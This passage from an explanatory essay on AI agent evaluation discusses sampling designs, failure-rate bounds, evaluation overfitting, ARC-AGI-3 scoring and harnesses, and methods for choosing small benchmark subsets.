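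The overall score also depends on the mix of games. The seven models averaged 15.5% on the 17 games that mainly tested visual processing and 3.6% on the four that mainly tested planning. If the set had included four visual-processing games and 17 planning games, with the same average for each kind, the overall score would have been nearly a fifth lower. The filters removed long games, which tend to need more planning and memory, so the 100 games may well have understated the gap in February 2026.

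These models are now several generations old. The revision adds a score of 12.5% on the ten public games for Claude Opus 4.6 with the agent software Claude Code, compared with 5.9% for Opus 4.5 with the standard software. Ying and colleagues attribute the rise to better software, but the model also changed, and ten games is a small sample. They also say the ten games faithfully represent the full set. The average scores are similar, but the public games require more than twice as much planning (2.2 against 0.95), and Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on them, while GPT-5.2 leads on the full set.

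Other tests with unfamiliar games show how quickly such results become outdated. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 beat 50 of the 70 games in *DiG-bench* (2026), in which players must discover the rules. At least one person had beaten each game on a first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 games without the rules and 69 with them, so its main obstacle was discovering the rules. Luo and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81% in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, which also uses unfamiliar games. These results can't replace the 8.5% figure, because the games and scoring are different, but they make it unsafe to quote the February result as a description of current AI.

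The ranking of the seven models on AI GameStore closely matches their ranking on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Seven models are too few for firm conclusions, but someone who only wants to know which model is best may learn little from the new population. Its main contribution is the comparison with people, which an index of models does not provide.

### Proportional samples and deliberate coverage

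A proportional sample contains each kind of environment in about the same proportion as the population. Its unweighted average score estimates the population average, but the sample provides very little evidence about rare kinds. If one environment in 100 depends mainly on social reasoning, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. AI GameStore has no games that depend mainly on memory and only one that depends mainly on social reasoning, so the models' average of 3.4% for social reasoning comes from that one game.

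An evaluator can instead include a set number of environments of every kind. Suppose 95% of an agent's tasks are ordinary and 5% are emergencies, and it succeeds in 90% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the emergencies. Its true average is 87.5%. If the evaluator tests 50 of each, the plain average will be about 65%, which doesn't describe any population of interest. Weighting each group's result by its real share, as Legg and Veness did with their groups of programs, brings the estimate back to 87.5%.

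The two designs measure different things precisely. The table gives the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) for 100 tasks.

| Design | Ordinary tasks | Emergencies | Error in overall average | Error for emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 95 | 5 | 3.1 points | 22 points |
| Equal coverage | 50 | 50 | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |

Here equal coverage makes the overall figure slightly less precise and the figure for emergencies three times as precise, which is a good trade for most safety questions. But equal coverage requires a list of kinds, and any kind missing from the list gets no coverage. Calculating the overall average also requires knowing the real share of each kind. The shop can count its past emergencies, but nobody knows what share of all future human games will depend on memory. When the shares are unknown, publishing the results by kind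 is more honest than combining them with invented weights.

### What 100 successes in a row leave open

An agent can have a high average score and still fail disastrously in a small share of environments. Suppose one agent scores 0.97 in every environment. Another scores 1 in 99% of environments but deletes the user's files in the remaining 1%, where it scores 0. The second agent has the higher true average, 0.99. A random sample of 100 environments also has a 37% chance of including none of those where it deletes files, in which case it gets a perfect score.

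The calculation can be turned around to find out what a clean result proves. If an agent fails in a share p of the population, the chance that n independently drawn environments show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, one looks for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

An agent that succeeds in all 100 test environments may therefore still fail in up to about 3% of environments. If it handles 10,000 tasks a day, that is up to 300 failures a day. This upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of environments tested. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 environments without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

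Deliberate coverage can need far fewer tasks than a proportional sample if the evaluator knows which tasks can lead to a failure. Suppose the agent can delete files only in tasks that involve cleaning up a disk, and these make up 1% of its work. Testing it on 100 clean-up tasks without a failure puts an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate in those tasks, and so 0.03% across all its work. A proportional sample would need around 10,000 tasks to show the same. But the smaller test is enough only if no other kind of task can lead to a deletion.

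These limits apply only to environments that could have entered the sample. If the sampling frame leaves out 5% of the population and the agent fails in every omitted environment, 100 successes are compatible with an overall failure rate of almost 8%.

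## New and hidden environments as a defence against memorising

Success in 100 test environments shows little about an agent if its developers knew those environments when they built it. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) gives an extreme example from Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car. Researchers know the best policy for this task, so anyone can submit a "learning algorithm" that already contains it and will outscore every competitor that has to learn.

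Milder versions happen without bad intent. A researcher tries several learning rates and several ways of describing the car's position, keeps whatever works best, and gradually builds knowledge of Mountain Car into the algorithm. A simulator makes this easy because it supplies unlimited data. Whiteson and colleagues call the result evaluation overfitting, meaning that the algorithm does well in the test but not in the population of environments it is meant for.

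They distinguish this from "fitting", or adapting an algorithm to its intended population, which they consider always desirable. A helicopter controller that copes only with realistic winds is well fitted. Whether an algorithm is overfitted therefore depends on the intended population.

### Drawing the test after the agent is finished

The remedy that Whiteson and colleagues propose has four steps:

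1. The evaluator publishes a distribution, meaning a set of environments and the probability of drawing each one.
2. Developers draw as many environments from it as they like and tune their agents.
3. They submit a finished agent.
4. The evaluator draws new environments from the same distribution, one for each trial, and runs the agent in them.

Developers can't know which environments will come up, even if they know everything about the distribution. In the lever worlds, the evaluator would toss a coin to choose between L and R after receiving the agent, so a developer could no longer count on winning by hardwiring one lever.

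If a published distribution only approximates the intended population, developers could exploit the differences. For instance, an evaluator may have limited information about typical winds, and developers could then exploit details of the simulated winds that real winds lack. Whiteson and colleagues therefore describe a secret version, in which developers get a fixed set of tuning environments but never see the distribution. Someone the developers trust has to run the tests and keep the distribution secret. Whiteson and colleagues thought this was feasible for a competition, where all the agents run at about the same time, but probably not for comparing agents over several years. Evaluators could instead draw the distribution itself at random from a range of plausible ones. That removes the need for secrecy but could take too many trials to be practical.

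The experiment concerned tile coding, which divides the range of each measurement, such as the car's position, into cells and learns values for them. The ordinary method must be given the range in advance, while an adaptive variant discovers it as it runs. This is no advantage in a single environment, because the developer can find the range by trial and error and enter it by hand.

Whiteson and colleagues created many variants of Mountain Car and two other standard tasks by adding disturbances of varying strength, rescaling and distorting the observations, and changing the starting conditions. They then compared the adaptive agent with one that had a fixed range wide enough for every variant and a "cheater" that received the correct range each time. For each kind of agent, they tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 tuning environments and ran the best combination in 100 new ones.

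The adaptive agent beat the wide-range agent in all three exercises and roughly matched the cheater. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the variants to favour adaptation. The experiment shows that their procedure can detect a kind of adaptability that testing in a single environment cannot, but it provides little evidence about how good tile coding is.

The 100 new environments also guard against luck in the tuning. Suppose that all 3,024 combinations were equally good, that scores ran from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 between environments, and that each combination's luck was independent. An average over 25 environments would then have a standard error of 0.04. The best of 3,024 such averages would typically be about 3.5 standard errors too high, making the winning combination look 0.14 better than it was.

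### CoinRun: new levels of one game

By 2018, researchers commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced a game called CoinRun to separate the training levels from the test levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The character dies if it touches an obstacle, and only the coin gives a reward. A program can generate about four billion levels, each from its own number.

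Each agent trained for 256 million steps in total, either on a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. It then played new levels without further training. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a small neural network and by a deeper one, averaged over five repetitions.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
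|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

A test on the training levels would have ranked these agents mostly in the wrong order. The small network trained on 100 levels scored 99.5% on those levels, more than the deeper network trained on unlimited levels. But the small network solved only two thirds of new levels, while the deeper network solved 98.3%.

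More training levels closed the gap, but the number needed depended on the network and the game. The deeper network almost stopped overfitting at 8,000 CoinRun levels, while the small one still had a gap at 16,000. In the random mazes, the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 mazes.

CoinRun tested agents on new levels of the same game, with the same controls, physics and purpose, and the coin always lay to the right. An agent could learn "go right and avoid obstacles" in training and follow that rule in every test level without learning anything about the goal. The mazes without loops are similar, because one rule solves infinitely many of them. Evaluators have to change a game's rules to test whether an agent can discover them.

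The difference also affects how precisely a test estimates an agent's performance across games. Suppose the agent's average score varies between games with standard deviation σ_g, and its score varies between levels of one game with standard deviation σ_l. With m randomly drawn games and k levels of each, the standard error of the overall average is

√( σ_g²/m + σ_l²/(m·k) ).

If σ_g is 0.3 and σ_l is 0.2, 1,000 levels of one game give an error of 0.30, while ten levels in each of 100 games give an error of 0.03. Both use the same number of runs, but adding levels to a single game reduces only the second term.

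### AutoEnv: changing the rules automatically

Designing 100 games by hand is slow, so Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had language models do most of the design. *AutoEnv* splits an environment into three layers that can change separately. The bottom layer contains the rules, including the effects of actions and the rewards. The middle layer determines how much the agent can observe, and the top layer presents the observation as text or pictures. The same rules can therefore produce a game in which the agent sees the whole map, another in which it sees only the nearby squares, and a third that uses different words for everything.

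AutoEnv starts from a theme and expands it into a description of goals, rules and rewards, then into a structured specification. Coding agents turn the specification into a program, a level generator and a checker, and repair errors until the program runs. Further checks reject environments that crash or can't produce valid levels. Of 100 themes, 65 led to an environment that passed, at an average cost of $4.12 each. Zhang, Peng and colleagues selected 36 of these, with 358 levels. Half of the environments give a single reward for success, and the other half let the agent accumulate rewards. The agent sees all the relevant information in 15 environments and only part of it in the other 21.

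One of the checks may have made the set less diverse. It compares a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, DeepSeek-V3.1, and discards an environment if the weaker model consistently earns more reward. Zhang, Peng and colleagues treat this as a sign that the rewards are close to random. It could also mean that the stronger model's habits work badly in that environment, and a diverse set should include some such environments.

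Seven language models scored between 12.0% (GPT-4o-mini) and 48.7% (o3) of the estimated maximum reward, with GPT-5 at 46.8%. All seven are now well behind the best models, so the scores mainly show that the environments were hard in 2025.

Eight of the environments use misleading words. Poison restores health, for example, and water reduces it. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues took environments with normal wording and reversed the words without changing the rules, performance fell by 68.8%. The fall shows how heavily the models relied on what words usually mean. This works in most environments, but in these it misleads an agent until it learns the new meanings. The models still averaged 40.7% in the original eight, compared with 34.9% in the others, probably because those eight happened to be simpler.

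### Does one way of learning work everywhere?

AutoEnv also tested methods that improve an agent between attempts. In each round, a language model analyses what the agent did and rewrites the agent's prompt or code. The agent practises on newly generated levels and takes the test on fixed ones. Zhang, Peng and colleagues report that methods which gained about 8 points in six environments gained only about 3 in all 36, and conclude that no fixed method works well as environments become more diverse.

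Their comparison is weaker support for this than it seems, because the model and the methods tested changed along with the number of environments. The 8-point gain, from 35.0% to 43.0%, came from the best of eight methods applied to DeepSeek-V3.1. The 3-point gain, from 39.4% to 42.4%, came from the best of four methods applied to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not include the earlier winner. The method that won on all 36 environments had gained only 3.7 points on the original six, so its decline was small. Zhang, Peng and colleagues also plot the average gain as environments are added, but they add them from largest gain to smallest, so the average has to fall.

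The results for individual environments are better evidence. In one of the six, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 62.7% without any learning method. When its prompt was rewritten based on its mistakes, it scored 52.3% or 88.5%, depending on which versions of the agent the method kept between rounds. Across all 36 environments, choosing the best of the four methods for each would have produced a score of 47.8%, compared with 42.4% for the best single method. Part of this advantage is luck, since the choice is made after seeing the scores. But an evaluator who tested a learning method in just one environment could easily have mistaken a harmful method for a good one, or the reverse.

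### ARC-AGI-3: hidden games without instructions

A generator gives developers as many environments to practise on as it gives the evaluator to test with. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs François Chollet's ARC tests, believes this weakened its first two tests, in which a system has to work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a language model can write similar puzzles, solve them, check its answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The model then needs little adaptation to solve hidden puzzles of the same kind.

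The Foundation's evidence includes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received a puzzle as a grid of numbers, in a prompt that contained neither the test's name nor any colours. In its reasoning, it still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. This suggests that its training data contained many ARC puzzles, though it doesn't show how much they raised the score.

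ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 games that a small studio made by hand. Twenty-five are public, 55 are "semi-private", for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 are "fully private", for a competition. (AI GameStore also keeps most of its games private.) The private games are harder than the public ones and have few mechanics in common with them. Unlike the tuning and test environments in Whiteson and colleagues' secret procedure, the public and private games deliberately come from different distributions, so scores on the public games can't be used to estimate scores on the private ones.

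The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last action or select a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry, gravity and other agents with goals. Nothing moves until the player acts. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

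The studio also tried to keep the games different from one another. It rejected a pair as too similar if one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a practical use of program length, but the test is lenient, because a program that solves both games can hardly be shorter than a good solution to the harder one alone. If the separate solutions are 1,000 and 500 lines long, the joint program will need about 1,000 lines. That is only a third shorter than the combined 1,500, so the pair passes even if the easier game adds nothing new. The rule therefore catches near-duplicates, and the designers have to judge subtler similarities themselves.

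Automated players made random moves for up to a million steps to find levels that someone could win by accident. A random player was not supposed to win a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, although the Foundation allowed exceptions for first levels. In one first level, a random player's chance of winning is 1 in 355.

### What "solvable by humans" means

The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, with one attempt each and no instructions. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

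The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

That figure is a score for efficiency. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took, and uses the middle person as the baseline (or the slower of the two middle ones). If the baseline is h actions and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

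(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Thinking and the use of internal tools don't count as actions. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level. An agent completes the first level in 20 actions, the second in 40 and the third in 80, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

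(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 11%,

although it completed three of the five levels. A low score can thus hide a fair amount of progress. The scores at the launch in March 2026 were low even so. An agent that completed only the first of five levels in every game, at the human pace, would have scored 6.7%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

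This table shows official ARC-AGI-3 results. The standard software is the same for every model, while the provider's software uses the model maker's general-purpose memory functions.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard software | Provider's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
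| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the July figure. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December scores, which the Foundation released on 4 December.

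The gap between the two columns comes mostly from memory. OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results and found that the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI switched on two settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material before it is lost. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

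According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all customers and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He also acknowledged that comparisons between models become less equal when each company uses its own settings. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard software, which puts every model under the same conditions, and the provider's software, which is closer to how customers use the model.

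Scores from the standard software can greatly understate what a model can do. With the provider's software, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, whether it did no extended reasoning or a great deal. With the standard software, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. The model could work out the rules of practically all the games if it kept its earlier thoughts, but a reader who saw only the 62.7% might conclude that it couldn't do so for many of them.

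Researchers who had seen three of the games built test-specific software for Claude Opus 4.6, and the Foundation tried it on games the researchers had not seen. With it, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another. The Foundation excludes such software from its official ranking because the score partly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote the software.

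### How much of the rise is learning

Scores on the public games alone could not show that models had learned anything. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying recorded human moves, just as the Brute replayed action sequences in Atari games. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games with software that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. Their method involves real discovery, but nobody could tell it from replay by its score on the public games.

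Replay is useless on games that neither the model nor its developers have seen, so ARC Prize (2026) says that nobody can memorise the hidden games. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in them also looks like learning. In one set of runs with the provider's software, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A player who tried actions blindly would have needed far more. The model also kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

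Once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although the Foundation had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they learned to win. This comparison of efficiency leaves out the cost of thinking. A run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester cost roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

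Another possible explanation for the high scores is that the games have leaked. Whenever the Foundation tests a commercial model on the semi-private games, it sends the games to the company's servers, so they become harder to keep secret as it tests more models. Whiteson and colleagues had this problem in mind when they doubted that secrecy could last for years. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the risk as small, and nothing in the published results suggests a leak.

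The fully private games avoid this risk because competitors' programs run offline. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. The same team had won a preview competition in August 2025 with 12.58%, though that competition used only three hidden games. The team therefore made large progress even where leaks were unlikely, but these programs were built for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores don't show what a general model can do.

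The other possibility is that companies trained their models on large numbers of similar games. Keeping the test games secret doesn't prevent this. The Foundation wants to exclude systems that were specially prepared, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Because the Foundation wants to measure how well a system handles any new task, such training would count as overfitting by the definitions of Whiteson and colleagues. It would count as fitting if the aim were to play games like these. An evaluator could find out more by testing the same models on unfamiliar games from a different designer, such as those in DiG-bench.

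The best models can probably now learn short, unfamiliar puzzle games while playing them, using fewer actions than most people. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester strengthens this conclusion, because it refers to the easier public games. Even if the 55 games were a random sample of all the games the studio might make, a model that succeeded in every one could still fail in about 5% of that population. They are not a random sample, and no calculation can extend the result to office work or scientific research.

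### Deterministic games with a definite end

ARC Prize does not present GPT-6 Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and definite goals, and so lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Learning takes far fewer attempts in a deterministic environment, because a single attempt shows what an action does in a given situation. Suppose instead that an action works either 40% or 60% of the time, and the agent has to find out which. If it judges by whether the action worked in more than half of its attempts, it needs about 65 attempts to be right 95% of the time. An agent that knows the exact rules of a deterministic environment can also plan a long sequence of moves and expect all of them to work.

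Other features make mistakes less serious. The game waits while the agent thinks, and some games let the agent undo a move, though this uses up an action. A company's agent that sends the wrong email or deletes a file may be unable to undo it.

Every level has a goal, which is hidden at first, and the game confirms success by moving to the next level. A researcher looking for a worthwhile problem gets no such signal. The Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is supposed to require new ideas and should appear in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal.

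Randomness would be easier to add than open-ended goals. The Foundation could apply sticky actions to its existing games, so that the player's previous move sometimes repeats in place of the one they chose. It would then have to retest people with sticky actions, because the current baselines come from players whose moves were always carried out as chosen.

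## How small a test set can be made

Large sets of environments are expensive to run, and developers who change their agent have to pay to run them again. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) estimates that training and testing the learning method Rainbow once in each of 57 Atari games takes 13,680 hours on a graphics processor, which costs about $36,000 at standard cloud prices. *Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of Claude Opus 4.8 on APEX-Agents, a set of 480 professional tasks, costs about $10,900.

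Evaluators therefore look for a small subset that gives nearly the same result as the full benchmark. A subset chosen this way will represent the wrong population if the benchmark does.

### Why many tasks add little

Two tasks are redundant if the same agents do well in both. Of all pairs of Atari games, Aitchison and colleagues found the highest correlation between Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which differ mainly in their graphics. Someone who knows how well several learning methods did in Alien therefore learns little more about them by testing them in Ms. Pac-Man. The second game still helps to catch hardwired policies, because a fixed sequence of moves that wins one game would fail in the other.

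Single pass-or-fail tasks rarely match so closely. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports an average correlation between tasks of 0.30 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work on a command line, and only 0.03 in Online Mind2Web, where they use websites. A total over many weakly correlated tasks can still be reliable, because luck on individual tasks averages out. In psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a total over n tasks with an average correlation of r:

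nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

A reliability of 1 means that another set of similar tasks would produce the same differences between agents. By this formula, randomly cutting Terminal-Bench from 89 to 39 tasks lowers its reliability only from 0.97 to 0.94, while randomly cutting Online Mind2Web from 300 to 95 tasks lowers its reliability from 0.90 to 0.75. An evaluator can therefore choose which Terminal-Bench tasks to keep almost at random, but has to choose more carefully for Online Mind2Web.

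### Predicting the score or preserving the ranking

A subset can be used to predict each agent's score on the full benchmark or to rank the agents correctly. Suppose three agents take a benchmark of 100 tasks, 20 of which form the subset.

| Agent | Full benchmark | Subset |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 10% |

The subset ranks the agents perfectly, yet every score is 30 points too low. Researchers often measure ranking by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which is 1 here. A τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order. For score prediction they use R², which compares the squared errors with the squared differences between the true scores and their average:

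R² = 1 − (30² + 30² + 30²) / (20² + 0² + 20²) ≈ −2.4.

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1. Predicting the average score of 60% for every agent would give an R² of 0, so the raw subset scores are much worse predictions than the average.

The evaluator could correct the predictions by adding 30 points, but that correction may be wrong for other agents. If a new agent scores 75% on the full benchmark and 35% on the subset, the corrected prediction is 65%, ten points too low. The agent still ranks second, as it does on the full benchmark. Shifting or stretching all the scores leaves the rankings unchanged, but adding a fixed number of points predicts scores accurately only if the shift is the same size for every agent.

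Aitchison and colleagues prove that even a ranking based on a subset of tasks can miss a difference between agents. If two agents do equally well on every task in the subset, their scores there can't show that one does better on an omitted task. In the lever example, testing only in World L can't distinguish "always left" from the learner, since both score 10 there. If the evaluator adds up subset scores with nonnegative weights, an agent that does at least as well as another on every task can't rank below it. This guarantee doesn't cover the usual case, where each agent is better at some tasks.

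### Five Atari games in place of 57

Papers on Atari agents usually report the median score over 57 games, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player 100. Aitchison and colleagues, including Hutter, who co-authored the universal intelligence measure, looked for the five games that best predict this median. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms, each with results for at least 40 games, and took logarithms so that games with huge scores would not dominate. For each of the roughly 3.8 million sets of five games, they fitted a weighted sum of the five scores to the median. They repeatedly fitted the weights to nine tenths of the algorithms and tested them on the remaining tenth, then kept the set with the smallest squared error. The search took about an hour on a 12-core computer.

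The winning set, Atari-5, consists of Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert.

| Games used | Typical error in the predicted median |
|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 27% |
| Three of the Atari-5 games | 14% |
| Atari-5 | 10% |
| Ten games | 7% |
| Seven games from the original DQN paper | 39% |

The choice of games matters more than their number here, since one well-chosen game predicts overall performance better than the seven from the DQN paper. Pong, one of those seven, predicts almost nothing because most algorithms reach its maximum score.

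The 10% figure is probably a little optimistic, because Aitchison and colleagues picked the best of millions of sets using the same 62 algorithms that the figure is based on. They also tried Atari-5 on the results of a later paper that compared four algorithms. Its predictions were 13% to 26% too low, perhaps because that paper used different game settings. Atari-5 ranked the algorithms correctly except that it swapped C51 and IQN, and the paper's conclusion about its own new algorithm would have been the same.

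Atari-5 predicts some games badly, especially those that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Many of the 62 algorithms did no better than random play in these games, so their scores contain little information about what a good explorer would do. Aitchison and colleagues advise researchers who care about exploration to test it separately.

### Keeping tasks of medium difficulty

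Work on shortening tests for language models began with question sets. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that 100 selected questions are enough to estimate a model's score on all 14,000 questions in MMLU accurately. Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks, often only dozens or hundreds, but each task costs far more to run. Ndzomga found in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data that one attempt at one software task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the agent. The leaderboard's 242 runs cost about $46,000 in total.

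Ndzomga selects the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that all agents solve, or that none solve, doesn't distinguish between them. If a share p of agents solves a task, then in a share 2p(1 − p) of all pairs, one agent solves it and the other fails. That share is 50% at p = 0.5, 42% at p = 0.3 and 18% at p = 0.1.

Ndzomga tested the rule by repeatedly choosing tasks without using the results of the agents to be ranked. The table gives the correlation between rankings on the subset and on the full benchmark in three situations: a new agent, an agent with software no earlier agent used, and agents in the order they joined the leaderboard.

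| Benchmark | Tasks | Kept | New agent | New software | In order of arrival | Median saving per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | – |
| GAIA (assistant questions) | 165 | 82 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | $70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repairs) | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 | $95 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | – | 0.95 | $39 |
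| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 28 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | $10 |
| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | $44 |
| Online Mind2Web (websites) | 300 | 95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 | $189 |

The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. On the six benchmarks with cost data, it would save about $447 of the $723 spent on running a typical agent, if the remaining tasks cost as much as the average task.

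Accuracy fell much less for rankings than for scores. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² fell from 0.90 for a new agent to 0.65 for new software, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. These figures are somewhat too high, because Ndzomga picked the best method after seeing the results.

The advantage of medium-difficulty tasks over random selection depends on the benchmark, much as one would expect from the Spearman–Brown formula. On Terminal-Bench, random subsets of the same size ranked agents just as well on average (0.98). On Online Mind2Web, the medium-difficulty tasks averaged 0.92, while random subsets averaged 0.81 and the worst scored 0.54.

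The rule fails on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, where only four of 65 tasks fall within the range. Most of the rule's benefit comes from leaving out the hardest tasks, which few existing agents can solve. Those tasks may be the ones that distinguish the next generation of agents from one another, so Ndzomga recommends rerunning the full benchmark after a large jump in capability.

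### Ranking agents or the models inside them

Ndzomga ranked complete agents, but many readers of a leaderboard want to know which language model is best. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and found that reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

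Extra tasks do little to improve the ranking of models, because some models suit some software better. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking approaches

σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/n).

Here σ_M² measures how much models' average performance across all software varies, σ_MA² measures how much a model's advantage depends on the software, and n is the number of software packages in the test. If the two variances are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one package, 0.67 with two or 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the benchmarks' model rankings by at most 0.10.

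Spreading the tasks over different benchmarks helps more. Hardy and colleagues project that a ranking of models across varied kinds of work would have a reliability of 0.44 if all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 if the same number came from nine. An evaluator who can run 200 tasks should therefore take about 20 from each of several benchmarks before running any one benchmark in full.

Some agents differ too little for either a subset or the full test set to show which is better. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) find in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, differ by less than the errors in the tests that grade them. A subset that reverses the order of two such neighbours therefore loses no real information.

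### Matching the pattern of past results

An evaluator can look for a subset whose mix of results resembles that of the whole benchmark, instead of judging each task separately. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) did this for computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and work with a mouse and keyboard. It treats each task as a point whose coordinates are the results of every earlier agent on that task, so tasks with similar results lie close together.

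They then minimise the "energy distance" between the subset and the benchmark. Apart from a scaling factor, this is twice the average distance from a subset task to a benchmark task, minus the average distance between tasks within the subset, minus the average distance between tasks within the benchmark. It is zero if the subset has the same mix of tasks as the benchmark.

Suppose agents A and B both solve two of four tasks, and only A solves the other two. The distance between two tasks is 0 if the same agents solve them and 1 otherwise. A subset with one task of each kind has an energy distance from the full set of 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A subset with the two tasks that both agents solve has an energy distance of 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the method selects the mixed subset.

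Aggarwal and colleagues started from 100 different subsets and swapped one task at a time as long as this lowered the energy distance. To decide how many tasks to keep, they left out each model in turn, chose a subset using the others, and compared the left-out model's scores on the subset and the full set. They took the smallest number of tasks for which the rank correlation was at least 0.95 both at that number and at the numbers just above and below it.

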